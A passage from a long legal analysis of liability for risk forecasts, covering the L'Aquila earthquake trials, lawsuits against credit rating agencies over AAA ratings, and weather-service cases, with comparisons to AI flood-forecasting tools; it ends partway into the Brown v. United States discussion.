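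The residents' own precaution, spending the night in the car, was much less of a burden than an organised evacuation. If the chance of a destructive earthquake that night was 1%, and such an earthquake would kill 300 of the city's roughly 70,000 people, an average resident's chance of dying was about 1 in 23,000. If a life is valued at 1 million euros, avoiding that risk was worth about 43 euros, far too little to justify evacuation but perhaps enough to justify a cold night in the car. If the chance of an earthquake was only 0.1%, avoiding the risk was worth about 4 euros. In either case, it was worth several times more for someone in a badly built house.

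So the study supports the decision not to evacuate L'Aquila, but it does not support telling people they could stop taking their own precautions. Jordan similarly argued that the authorities, distracted by Giuliani, neither emphasised the increase in risk nor concentrated on advising people how to prepare. A seismologist writing for PNSN, an earthquake-monitoring network in the north-western United States, argued that both sides in the trial overlooked the most important number, the chance that a particular resident would die in the next 24 hours.

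### The convictions of 2012

The trial took 31 hearings between September 2011 and October 2012. The charge covered 37 deaths and five injuries. Ordinary carelessness that causes a death is a crime in Italy, so the prosecution did not have to meet the much higher English standard for gross negligence manslaughter.

The prosecution argued that the seven experts had a statutory duty to assess the risk and that their assessment was "approximate, generic and ineffective". It also accused them of giving the authorities and the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information. It did not argue that they should have predicted the earthquake, as Physics Today reported during the trial. The judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had asked for four years, according to International Business Times.

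Other seismologists gave some of the evidence against the analysis. Christian Del Pinto testified that the experts had been wrong to see little chance of a sudden jump in magnitude within a swarm, because one had occurred on 30 March, the day before they met. Scientific American's *California Seismologist Testifies against Scientists in Italy Quake Manslaughter Trial* describes the evidence of a former chief seismologist of California's transport department, who thought the experts knew how dangerous the area was and had failed to advise its residents. The prosecutor Fabio Picuti, quoted in RenewEconomy's *Scientists found guilty for L'Aquila earthquake deaths… but why?*, pointed out that Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, had in effect denied that a swarm is a precursor of a large earthquake. Published studies and the known views of others in the room contradicted this, but it seems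 nobody objected.

These criticisms of the meeting are fair, but they are weaker as an explanation of the deaths, because a thorough analysis would still have produced a probability of about 1% or less. The judge had to assume that residents who stayed in bed after hearing "improbable" would have gone outside after hearing a more careful account of the same low risk.

### Whether science was on trial

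The verdict appalled seismologists. Susan Hough of the US Geological Survey called it "a sad day for science" in the Taipei Times (2012). According to Scientific American, Stein had told reporters when the trial opened that the ability to predict earthquake hazards was "frankly, lousy". He said prosecution would make sense only if scientists knew how to predict them and someone had done it wrong. The American Geophysical Union warned that the risk of litigation might deter scientists from advising governments, Physics Today reported.

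The usual reply to the protesters was that nobody had prosecuted the seven for failing to predict an earthquake. Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial* made this point before the trial, and Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, still considered "trial of science" the wrong label when the case ended. The reply describes the charge correctly but doesn't address a valid concern the protesters had. Billi had convicted six scientists partly because of the quality of their reasoning at a meeting of experts, and a scientist who fears prison for a weak argument in such a meeting has good reason not to attend.

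The dispute about blame involved the scientific question of whether a swarm is a warning of a large earthquake. The experts were right that it is not a reliable sign, since on Stein's figure more than 98% of such swarms lead to nothing worse. But an unreliable sign can still raise the probability a great deal, and Jordan told Discover that small earthquakes may immediately raise the risk of a large one as much as a thousandfold. "Not a precursor" is therefore true only in the sense that a large earthquake probably won't follow, and should not be taken to mean that the swarm makes no difference to the risk.

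The claim about energy was worse, because it implied that each tremor made a large earthquake less likely when the evidence suggested the opposite. Small tremors also release too little energy for the claim to hold. Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake like the one that struck L'Aquila releases roughly 2,800 times as much as a magnitude 4 shock. The hundred magnitude 4 shocks that Bertolaso mentioned in his telephone call would together have released less than 4% of that earthquake's energy.

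### Six acquittals and one conviction

In November 2014 a court of appeal acquitted the six scientists. Their lawyers had argued that nobody had proved a link between the meeting and the residents' behaviour, that the scientists were not responsible for De Bernardinis's statements, and that their own statements at the meeting were correct. Giulio Selvaggi, one of the six, pointed out that they had shown a map that marked L'Aquila in the colour for the highest hazard. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years and suspended it.

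The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, confirmed both results on 20 November 2015. It rejected every appeal against the acquittals, according to INGV, the national geophysics institute, whose former president was one of the six. The court published its reasons in March 2016. *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* (Cavallo, 2016) quotes the two passages that explain why the results differed. Cavallo is not a lawyer and sides firmly with the scientists.

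The judges held that the trial court had tried to rigidly constrain the process of acquiring knowledge, perhaps because it had confused that process with informing the public. They said that intellectual inquiry must be completely free and that a scientist's social responsibility starts when the work becomes public. The experts had met in private to advise the department, which was responsible for informing the population. This reasoning applies less clearly to Barberi than to the other five, since he also answered journalists' questions after the meeting.

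The other passage concerns officials who inform the public about danger. The court considered this part of protecting the public, since what people hear affects what they do. It therefore required the information to be transparent and scientifically correct, and the language to be clear, understandable and unambiguous. De Bernardinis had told people that there was no danger before the meeting with the scientists took place, so he could not have been repeating anything they said there.

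Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World after the appeal that the split verdict seemed "an appropriate criminal outcome". It is narrower and more defensible than the first verdict because it punishes a false public statement but not a debatable analysis. However, it leaves a gap, because if experts give an official a vague analysis in private and the official simplifies it badly, only the official is held responsible.

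### How words can cause a death

To convict De Bernardinis of manslaughter, the courts had to find that his words led people to stay inside. Italian lawyers call this psychological causation. The chain runs from the broadcast to a resident's decision that it is safe to stay, and then to the resident's death when the house collapses. The decision is a mental event, so nobody can observe it, and nobody can ask the resident about it after the death.

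All three courts started from Franzese, a leading judgment of 2002. Under Franzese, proving causation requires a general rule that connects the type of cause to the type of effect, and then proof that the rule explains the particular case. The rule may be a scientific law or a generalisation from common experience. The trial court relied on a social psychology theory about how communities form shared beliefs. The appeal court replaced this theory with ordinary experience of how people react to authoritative advice, and the Court of Cassation agreed.

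The Court of Cassation held that courts can make statistical generalisations about human behaviour ("most people in this situation do this"), but must then check whether the individual fits the pattern. It rejected the view that human choices have causes but follow no general laws. Under that view, a court could ask only whether a statement was of a kind likely to influence people, and parliament would have to list the kinds. The judges objected that courts would then convict people for saying something dangerous without proof that it had harmed anyone.

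The courts made that check victim by victim, mainly from the testimony of relatives and friends. Crispi lists what they looked for:

- The victim had found the message reassuring.
- The message had been decisive in the choice to stay at home.
- If the victim had gone out after the earlier shocks, he or she would not have returned before 3:32.

Guido Fioravanti, who lost both parents, gave evidence relevant to this test. He explained that his parents would have fled on other occasions, but that night they reminded each other of what the commission had said and stayed. A resident would fail the test if they had never gone outside after a tremor, had not heard the reassurance, or usually went back to bed after an hour.

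The appeal concerned 29 deaths. The judges held De Bernardinis responsible for 13 and cleared him of the other 16, because they were not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that his words had caused those deaths. In law, the same broadcast caused some deaths but not others, because each listener had different habits and may have understood it differently.

The evidence was far from ideal because relatives testified two and a half years after the earthquake, when everyone in L'Aquila knew what the trial was about, and many of them were also claiming damages. Even an honest witness can remember a casual remark about the commission as more important than it was. Evidence of a family's habits is stronger, because several neighbours may have seen them sleeping in their car until 31 March and at home afterwards. Cavallo objects more broadly that a causal link based on probability can never be certain,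 so it should never support a conviction. That reasoning would rule out every conviction, because all evidence about past events leaves some uncertainty. The criminal standard excludes only reasonable doubt.

The defence also argued that psychological causation belongs to crimes such as incitement and fraud, where one person deliberately influences another's thinking. It said the residents of L'Aquila had felt the two shocks themselves and were free to leave, so their own decision to stay broke the causal link between any reassuring message they had heard and their deaths.

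The trial court answered that the residents' choice to stay was free only in appearance, because the information behind it was incomplete and untrue. Crispi, following an earlier commentator, explains that this answer confuses two issues. Whether De Bernardinis spoke carelessly depends on the soundness of the information, but his words' influence on a resident depends only on whether the resident believed them and treated them as a good reason to stay. When people freely act on advice, the advice is still one of the causes of what they do. If free choice always broke the chain of causation, no claim for negligent misstatement could succeed, because every such claim involves someone who chose to rely on a statement.

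### A low probability and no danger

On this view of causation, a truthful forecast can also keep people indoors. If De Bernardinis had announced a 1% chance of a destructive earthquake, some residents would have found that reassuring, gone to bed and died. Since both this announcement and the one he made would count as causes of death, the legal difference between them has to be whether he was at fault in making them.

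People told that the risk of a large earthquake is 1% can decide for themselves how to respond. A family in a modern building may stay, while a family in a cracked stone house sleeps in the car. "No danger" amounts to a risk of 0%, which is below everyone's threshold for taking precautions, so it implies that both families should stay. A large earthquake would also prove "no danger" false, but it could not disprove a 1% forecast.

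Measures of accuracy such as the Brier score barely penalize a forecaster for reporting a small risk as zero. If the true risk is 1%, a forecast of 0% scores on average only 0.0001 worse than a forecast of 1%. A tool that rounds small risks down to zero could therefore have an excellent record and still withhold a warning from the people who would have acted on it.

The experts' own statement, that a large earthquake was "improbable" but impossible to exclude, was true and did not tell anyone to abandon a precaution. But it gave no number and did not mention that the risk was well above normal, so a resident could not tell whether it meant 1% or 0.01%. A geologist's post on All-geo suggests how the misunderstanding may have arisen. L'Aquila is always at risk of a large earthquake, so an expert who says there is no *elevated* risk does not mean there is no risk, but most people, perhaps including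 De Bernardinis, would hear it that way. In this case even "no elevated risk" would have been wrong, because the swarm had raised the risk.

Software can give false reassurance without an official's involvement. Whoever decides that a flood tool should label a 1% risk "safe" makes the same mistake as De Bernardinis. The label's effect might be easier to prove than the effect of his statement was in L'Aquila, because a log can record when a user opened the forecast and whether the user then cancelled an evacuation.

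### Whether the residents were careless

Civil courts later considered whether the victims should have protected themselves that night. In October 2022, Judge Monica Croci of the L'Aquila civil court found that victims of an apartment building collapse in via Campo di Fossa had been "objectively" careless to stay and sleep there despite the two shocks that everyone had felt (L'Indipendente, 2022). She assigned them 30% of the fault (VelvetMag, 2022), so the builder and government ministries had to pay only part of the damages (Blitz Quotidiano). L'Indipendente's *L'Aquila, il Comune chiede i soldi indietro ai familiari di 27 vittime* (2023) reports that the city then asked the families of 27 victims to pay its legal costs.

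The ruling is hard to reconcile with the criminal case. Nine of the 37 deaths in the original charge happened at that address, and the prosecution argued that those people stayed inside because officials had reassured them. The ruling also fits badly with the estimates of risk. At a probability of 1% or less, going outside was a sensible precaution for anyone who knew that the building was weak. But it's difficult to call an average resident careless for staying in bed when the deputy head of civil protection had just announced that there was no danger.

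Seven students died in another building, in via Gabriele D'Annunzio. Their families sued the government and lost, and the court of appeal upheld the ruling in July 2024. According to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti*, the judges attributed the deaths to the students' own incautious decision to stay, found no proof that the experts had set out to calm the population, and ordered the families to pay about 14,000 euros in costs. De Bernardinis's conviction did not help the families because, as Il Sussidiario's *SENTENZA CHOC TERREMOTO L'AQUILA* explains, it did not establish that his words had reassured these particular students. The criminal appeal had also required separate proof for each person.

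Calling the students incautious risks outcome bias. The Court of Cassation has since warned against this in a criminal case about an avalanche that buried a hotel at Rigopiano. According to QuotidianoPiù (2025), courts must judge fault strictly by what people could know beforehand, since in hindsight there is always something that would have avoided the harm. The court also held that people cannot be blamed merely because an event was possible, unless there were objective warning signs. L'Aquila had such signs in the swarm and the two shocks that night. But an official whose job was to interpret such signs had told residents that they were favourable, and a fair judgment of what the residents could know must include that assurance.

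## Opinion or fact: lawsuits over credit ratings

De Bernardinis told people flatly that there was no danger. Credit rating agencies make more guarded forecasts, grading debts by how likely the borrower is to repay, and they have more experience than any other companies of defending such forecasts in court. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, investors who had lost money on highly rated products sued the three largest agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. The agencies replied that a rating is an opinion about the future and that such an opinion cannot be false.

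### What AAA says about default

S&P's highest grade, AAA, means that the borrower's capacity to pay is "extremely strong", and Moody's highest, Aaa, means "minimal credit risk", according to the definitions quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014). Grades from AAA down to BBB count as investment grade, and anything lower is junk. Many institutions may buy only debt above a set grade. CLMR's *Federal Court Ruling a Landmark Decision Against Credit Ratings Agency*, an article from a research centre at the University of New South Wales, reports that S&P claimed a AAA product should survive an event like the Great Depression.

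A rating is therefore a risk score. The probability behind it is clearest for structured products, which are investments that a bank assembles from other debts or from contracts about them. *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Jagot, 2012), the Australian judgment discussed below, gives the limit for one such product. To earn AAA, the product had to default in fewer than 0.728% of simulations of its ten-year life.

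The simulations use the Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a random path for the markets, tracks the product along it, records whether investors get their money, and starts again, usually 100,000 times. Fewer than 728 of those runs could end in default. With so many runs, luck in the draws moves the result by only about 0.03 percentage points. The analyst's inputs matter far more because they stay the same in every run. If the analyst assumes that markets are calmer than they are, that error affects all 100,000 runs.

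### The agencies' defence

Rating agencies rely on an old rule that a claimant alleging misrepresentation must normally show a false statement of past or present fact. Courts treat most statements about the future as opinion, and a rating sounds like a prediction because it concerns the likelihood that investors will be repaid.

The argument has some force, because a default rate just under 0.728% still allows about seven defaults in every thousand such products. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rating is faulty, and that a faulty rating means a true default risk of 10%. A default then raises the chance of a fault to about 60%. But that estimate depends on two assumed figures that an agency would dispute, and ten defaults in the same financial crisis are not independent evidence.

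In the United States the agencies also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They publish many of their ratings to the public, much as a financial newspaper does. Under a rule from libel law, a person who sues over a statement on a matter of public concern must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker was not just careless but knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. In *Compuware v. Moody's* (2007), a federal appeals court rejected a company's defamation claim because it considered credit ratings "predictive opinions" with no factual content that anyone could prove false.

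The last part of the defence rests on disclaimers. The agencies warned readers that ratings were subjective views and not recommendations to buy, and that investors should study a product for themselves.

### Three ways an opinion can mislead

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) gives the clearest account of when an opinion can create liability. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, stated in a filing before a share sale that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, claiming that Omnicare's stated belief was wrong but not that it was dishonest.

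The court held that being wrong was not enough. An honest opinion does not become a false statement of fact when events contradict it, and the statute was no invitation to "Monday morning quarterback" a company's opinions, which is an American phrase for outcome bias. But an opinion can still mislead in three ways, which the court illustrated with a chief executive who believes that her company's televisions have the sharpest picture on the market:

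- She does not believe it. Every statement of opinion asserts at least one fact, that the speaker holds the opinion.
- She includes a false fact, for instance by adding "because we use a patented technology" when the company has no such technology.
- She leaves out facts about her basis for the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable listener would assume. She may never have looked at a competitor's specifications.

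The third way applies even to honest people. A company may mislead investors if it calls its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer, but it does not mislead them by leaving out one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved. A claimant also has to identify particular facts about what the speaker did or knew, which the court called "no small task".

The statute in this case applies to companies that sell securities and does not require proof of carelessness, so the decision does not directly govern negligence claims against rating agencies. But the justices drew heavily on the general law of misrepresentation, and their three categories are a useful test for any expert opinion. An Australian judge had already examined a AAA rating in enough detail that all three can be applied to it.

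### A bet on 250 companies

The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) in 2006. CPDO investors in effect sold insurance against default by 250 companies in North America and Europe. The price of such insurance, called the credit spread, is a yearly percentage of the debt insured, quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). At 36 basis points, the seller earns 36,000 euros a year for insuring 10 million euros of debt. The seller loses money when a company defaults, and also when spreads rise, because the existing contract then pays less than the market price and costs money to close.

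The CPDO replaced its contracts every six months. It could insure 15 times the money invested, so a net loss of 6% on the insured debt would wipe out 90% of the investment, at which point it shut down. If it earned enough before that happened, it stopped taking risks and repaid investors in full. After losses it increased its exposure, up to the limit, to win the money back. ABN Amro itself compared this to a gambler who doubles the bet after losing. The strategy worked as long as spreads that had risen soon fell back towards their long-run average.

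ABN Amro had hired two former S&P employees and knew how S&P would model the product. It found inputs that kept the simulated default rate below 0.728% and pressed S&P to use them. S&P had planned to assume a spread volatility (a measure of how sharply spreads move) of 35% and a long-run average spread of 72 basis points. With ABN Amro's other inputs, either figure would have ruled out a AAA rating.

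ABN Amro told S&P in five written messages that the actual volatility had averaged 15%, when it was about 28%. Jagot found that S&P could easily have calculated the figure but never did. ABN Amro also proposed a long-run spread nearly double the historical average. S&P's rating committee resisted and chose a lower spread, but combined it with the mistaken 15%. The last column of the table shows a change to each input that would have lost the AAA rating on its own.

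| Input | Actual figure | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's model | Change that loses AAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volatility | About 28% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Long-run average spread (basis points) | Just over 50 | 100 | 40 for one year, then 80 | 40 for two years, then 80 |
| Starting spread (basis points) | 36 at first, 29 by 31 October 2006 | 36 | 36 | 32 |

S&P knew that the product would lose its AAA rating if the model assumed a second year at 40 basis points, and its only reason for stopping at one year was that this gave the desired result. The model also assumed a 7% gain from renewing the contracts every six months. Without that gain, the rating would have dropped from AAA to junk. The product also did better in the model when the long-run spread was higher, which was another warning sign because higher spreads mean that investors see more risk. One S&P employee thought that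 ABN Amro had "gamed" the model, intentionally or not.

The Australian versions were called Rembrandt notes. S&P rated the first series AAA in September 2006, using a simulation that was a month old. Spreads had since fallen to about 32 basis points, low enough that the notes no longer qualified for AAA. By the time S&P rated the second series, on 31 October, it had recognised that it should assume 25% volatility. But it treated the notes as a copy of the first series and rated them AAA without doing any modelling.

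Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million worth of the second series from a financial adviser, Local Government Financial Services (LGFS). During the financial crisis, spreads rose and did not fall back. The notes shut down in October 2008, and the councils lost more than 90% of their money.

### Why the judge found the rating misleading

Jagot accepted that long periods of rising spreads were always a risk of the product and that competent analysts could reasonably choose different inputs. But they had to test the product under both normal conditions and exceptional but plausible ones, and S&P's volatility figure represented neither. She concluded that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes AAA. She based this on what the model would have produced in 2006 with defensible inputs, not on the loss, so her reasoning would have held even if the notes had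 repaid everyone.

HFW's *Alarm bells for Financial Institutions and their insurers* (2012) explains that calling the rating an opinion did not protect S&P. The judge held that AAA conveyed both that S&P considered the notes' capacity to pay extremely strong and that it had reached this view on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. S&P knew that neither was true.

*Omnicare* was decided more than two years later, but these findings fit its categories closely. The strongest match is the missing basis, since investors would assume that an agency had checked the most important inputs and run its model on the product it was rating. ABN Amro's marketing also contained a false statement of fact. It explained AAA as a modelled default rate below 0.728%, but nobody at S&P had modelled the second series. This claim was about a calculation, so uncertainty about future markets could not excuse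 it.

An agency's sincerity is harder to judge because it has many employees. Around the time of the second rating, the senior analyst involved called the ratings "analytical bs at its worst", and another employee called the affair "a real mess". Those remarks alone might resemble the junior lawyer's doubts, but they carry more weight because S&P had already accepted that its volatility figure was wrong and left the rating in place.

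S&P's disclaimers failed as well. According to CLMR, the judge reasoned that banks pay for ratings because investors rely on them, and that it would have been "extraordinary" if the councils had not done so. She divided liability for the councils' losses equally between S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS.

### A duty to a known class

On appeal, S&P admitted that the rating was flawed but denied that it owed investors a duty of care. It had no contract with them and didn't know who they were. It publishes tens of thousands of ratings that almost anyone can read, and it argued that a duty to all those readers would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees".

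Three appeal judges unanimously rejected this in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014). Clarke and Edwards (2014) explain in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* why the possible claims were limited. Only buyers of Rembrandt notes could sue. S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, so it could work out that there would be at most 80 investors. The risk lasted only as long as the rating, or the notes' ten-year life. An agency in that position can estimate its potential liability for carelessness without knowing the investors' names.

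The judges also relied on the investors' inability to check the rating. The councils could not reproduce S&P's model and, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals*, had no other information about the notes' creditworthiness. S&P's duty was only to take reasonable care in forming and expressing its opinion, which answers its point about guarantees. If S&P had rated the notes carefully and they had failed anyway, the councils would have had no claim against it.

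Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would follow the decision. They think the decision lets investors recover money without trying to judge the risk themselves, when those investors could pay for advice or buy something simpler. The objection is reasonable when the investor is a bank, and CMS's *Financial lines* also expects claims to be much harder for sophisticated investors or over simple products. It is less persuasive for a town council, and these councils did have an adviser, who recommended the notes. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) describes the original ruling as probably the first judgment anywhere against a rating agency for negligence or misleading conduct.

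### How American courts divided

American courts have both rejected and accepted the opinion defence. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank sued rating agencies over their ratings of Cheyne, a structured investment vehicle (a fund that borrows for short periods to buy longer-term debts). In 2009 a federal judge in New York agreed that free-speech law normally protects ratings, but held that it did not protect these because the agencies had given them only to a select group of investors. In 2012 the same court held that a rating is more than a belief, since by issuing one an agency tells investors that it has analysed data and reached a conclusion based on facts.

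In *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012), the agencies asked the judge to reconsider her ruling that a rating could support a claim for negligent misrepresentation. They relied on an earlier appeal decision, *Fait v. Regions*, under which a false opinion created liability only if the speaker did not believe it. The Supreme Court later recognized that an honest opinion can mislead, which undercuts that argument. The parties in the Abu Dhabi case settled in 2013, before trial.

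CalPERS, California's public pension fund, had invested 1.3 billion dollars in Cheyne and two similar vehicles, all rated AAA. In 2014 the California Court of Appeal allowed its claim to continue for two reasons that also matter for other forecasts. First, experts can be liable for an opinion as if it were a statement of fact when they give it deliberately to people who lack their special knowledge. The agencies had seen the vehicles' confidential holdings and helped to design their structure. Second, the ratings were partly about the present, because the agencies were telling investors that the vehicles, as built, were able to pay.

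CalPERS also had detailed evidence about the basis for the ratings. The agencies had foreseen that a market crisis might stop the vehicles from borrowing, but assumed that the vehicles could then sell their assets to repay investors. Ann Rutledge, a former Moody's employee, testified that nothing supported this assumption. The same crisis would also depress the price of the assets, and 28 vehicles would be trying to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth at once. The model had in effect treated the failure to borrow and the failure to raise enough money from asset sales as separate, although they were closely connected.

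The court decided only that CalPERS had enough evidence to avoid early dismissal under a California law against suits that suppress free speech, not that the agencies were liable. It left the First Amendment defence open, but noted that the ratings were meant for a limited class of investors. It also found the disclaimers unpersuasive at that stage, because a warning to do your own research does not reveal that the agency lacked a reasonable basis for its rating.

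Five Ohio pension funds, by contrast, lost their case against Standard & Poor's. They had bought 308 mortgage-backed securities, all with top ratings, and estimated their losses at $457 million, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *OH Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's* (2012). The trial court, in *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's*, accepted that the ratings were "predictive opinions" and dismissed the case because the funds had not specifically alleged either fraud or a duty owed to them. The appeal court agreed in December 2012, a month after the first Australian judgment. Cahill's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Claims Against The McGraw-Hill Companies* (2012), a notice from S&P's lawyers, reports the appeal court's view that general criticism did not show that S&P disbelieved its ratings of these securities.

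This contrast reflects partly different views about opinions and partly different evidence. CalPERS had statements from former employees of S&P and Moody's, and the Australian judge had the agency's emails and model inputs. The Ohio funds challenged 308 ratings at once, with little evidence about how the agencies had produced any particular one. They would probably have struggled under *Omnicare* too, since it requires particular facts about the speaker's inquiry. Those facts are usually in the agency's files, which an American claimant can normally see only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

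### Settlements and the European right to sue

The US Justice Department, which had the power to demand documents before suing, accused S&P in 2013 of defrauding investors. It focused on S&P's repeated claim that its ratings were objective and independent of its business interests. S&P argued that such claims were too vague for anyone to rely on, but the judge let the case proceed. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay 1.375 billion dollars to the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that concern for its relationships with issuers had affected decisions about when to update one of its models. It paid CalPERS another 125 million dollars in a separate settlement.

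The government avoided much of the argument about predictions by focusing on claims about how the company worked. Internal documents can disprove a claim like "business interests do not affect our ratings," whereas "this security will probably repay you" is an opinion about the future. The case settled without a final ruling on either kind of statement, so it has little value as a precedent.

In 2013, the European Union gave investors a narrow right to sue under Article 35a of its regulation on rating agencies. The agency must have broken one of the regulation's listed rules, intentionally or with gross negligence, and the breach must have affected the rating. The investor must also show reasonable reliance on the rating. Clarke and Edwards explain that this condition serves the EU's aim of making investors depend less on ratings.

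The investor must present accurate and detailed information about the breach. Under the article, national courts must consider that some of this information may be available only to the agency, but the burden of proof stays with the investor. An investor with the Ohio funds' evidence would probably fail, and even the Australian councils would have had to prove more than they did in negligence. Their best evidence would have been S&P's decision to rate the second series after recognising its error. S&P's use of the untested 15% figure in the first series looks more like ordinary carelessness, although a court might have called it gross negligence because the input was so important.

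### What "5%" implies about the tool behind it

When a flood tool shows the campsite operator "5%", the figure could mean two things. "Our model's output is 5%" is a fact that a log can confirm. "The risk tonight is 5%" is closer to an expert opinion, because the answer depends on which nights and rivers the developer treats as similar. Even without the words "we believe", a probability conveys uncertainty about the flood. But it conveys none about the number itself, and a user may reasonably assume that the developer had good grounds for it.

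On the reasoning in these cases, a developer who sells the tool for decisions about flooding probably implies at least the following:

- The tool calculated the number by its stated method from current data about this river. Software errors can make this false without anyone's knowledge. Euromoney's *Australian CPDO court ruling unlikely to inflict wider damage on rating industry* reports that a coding error at Moody's had set some CPDO ratings 1.5 to 3.5 notches too high.
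- Somebody has compared the tool's past forecasts with what happened, using floods that the developer did not use to build it.
- The training data include rivers reasonably like this one, or the developer has some other reason to expect the model to work here.
- The developer knows of no result that seriously contradicts the number for this user.

The last of these would apply to the developer in the earlier example whose tool was calibrated overall but not on tributaries. If the developer had seen the tributary results and still showed a plain "5%" to campsites there, the number would mislead users. One bad result among 100 small subgroups, which chance alone could produce, is more like the junior lawyer's doubt, and a reasonable user would not expect to hear about it.

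A more precise number implies more careful work. The US Supreme Court observed that an executive who believes there are "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" seems to have investigated more closely than one who believes there are enough. By the same reasoning, "4.7%" implies more care than "about 5%", and both imply more than "low". Software prints decimal places whether or not the evidence justifies them, so a developer can imply a careful study by accident. A vague label doesn't always protect the developer, though. The Australian courts gave the rating "AAA" a precise meaning because S&P had published one.

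A useful warning has to address the basis for the number. "We have not tested this model on rivers with a catchment below 50 square kilometres" shows the operator what is missing and removes the false impression. "For information only, do not rely on this forecast" does neither, and it resembles the disclaimers that failed to protect S&P in Australia. Context also matters, because a chatbot's guess at a flood risk in answer to a casual question implies much less testing than the same number on a subscription service for campsites.

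### Where ratings and AI forecasts differ

The issuer of a security usually chooses the rating agency and pays for the rating. In the CalPERS case, the fee often depended on whether the product went on sale, which in practice required a high rating. The developer of a flood tool has no similar reason to understate the risk, because the operator who pays for the tool wants to know about floods. Developers of some other AI tools have incentives closer to those of the agencies. If a lender pays for a model to reassure the buyers of its loans, the lender gains from a low risk estimate while the buyers bear the loss. The customer's stake in the estimate is then good evidence about whether the developer had a reasonable basis for it.

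ABN Amro could also redesign its product and argue for different inputs until the model gave the result it wanted. Forecasts about a river don't have this problem, but credit scores sometimes do, because a loan applicant can learn what raises the score and change that without becoming any more likely to repay.

A test of sincerity is hard to apply to software, because a model does not believe its output in the ordinary sense and usually no employee sees a particular "5%" before the user does. A court would have to ask what the developer's staff believed about the tool. If they knew that it understated flood risk and sold it anyway, their conduct would resemble S&P's in its second Rembrandt rating. Otherwise the claim would depend on false facts or a missing basis for the forecast, neither of which requires the model to believe anything.

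AI tools also tend to leave better evidence of how accurate their forecasts are. ABN Amro had invented the CPDO only months before S&P rated it, so the product had no track record and the judge had to examine the inputs to the rating. A flood tool, by contrast, may give thousands of 5% forecasts a year. A developer who could have compared them with recorded floods but didn't has a weak excuse for calling the number a mere opinion.

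The audience may be the most important difference. S&P could work out that at most 80 investors would buy the Rembrandt notes. A developer that sells flood forecasts to registered campsites is in a similar position because it has a customer list, unlike the publisher of a public map. A camper who never saw the forecast belongs to neither audience, so their claim would have to rest on a duty that does not depend on their having relied on the forecast.

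## Why weather services are rarely held liable

People who sue over a bad weather forecast almost always lose, even though public weather services have the largest and least definite audience of any forecaster and their mistakes can cause deaths. The lawyer and physicist Ronald Standler, cited in *Someone to Blame* (Klein, 2003), analysed every reported American case on negligent weather forecasting and found that claimants had lost nearly all of them. In most of those cases the defendant was the federal government, which has a legal protection that private developers lack.

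### Suing the United States

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for harm caused by the negligence of government employees, wherever a private person would be liable in similar circumstances. Of the Act's exceptions, the most relevant here is the discretionary function exception, which bars any claim based on how an agency or employee used discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". It therefore protects even a careless decision, as long as the decision is the kind of social, economic or political choice that Congress wanted to stop judges from second-guessing through damages claims.

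Courts apply the exception in two steps. They first ask whether the employee had a choice. The employee had none if a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribed exactly what to do. If there was a choice, courts then ask whether policy considerations, such as cost, could influence that kind of choice. When the rules leave the choice to the employee, courts presume that policy guided it.

A separate exception bars claims arising from misrepresentation, even when it was careless rather than deliberate, so the government can often defeat a claim for negligent misstatement as well.

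### The missing buoy

On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats, the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank, a fishing ground far offshore. Their crews had heard the National Weather Service predict good weather. By the time the service broadcast a gale warning at 5 a.m. the next day, the boats were already in the gale and could not turn back because of the wind's direction. The late-morning broadcast predicted winds of 40 to 50 knots and seas of 15 to 25 feet, but the *Sea Fever* was by then in winds of over 70 knots and seas of 30 to 40 feet. Three men died when the *Fairwind* sank, and a fourth went overboard from the *Sea Fever*.

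A government weather buoy on Georges Bank had been sending erratic wind readings since at least 9 September. The national forecasting centre could not tell which readings were wrong, so it stopped passing any of them to the local offices that wrote the forecasts. Two replacement buoys broke loose, and nobody tried to repair the original again. An expert told the trial court that with correct readings the service should have predicted the storm in time for both boats to return. The judge agreed, found the government negligent and awarded the families $1.25 million.

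The appeals court reversed the award in *Brown v. United States* (1986). Judge Bailey Aldrich was willing to assume that leaving the buoy unrepaired was unreasonable, but he still held that the government was not liable, for three main reasons.

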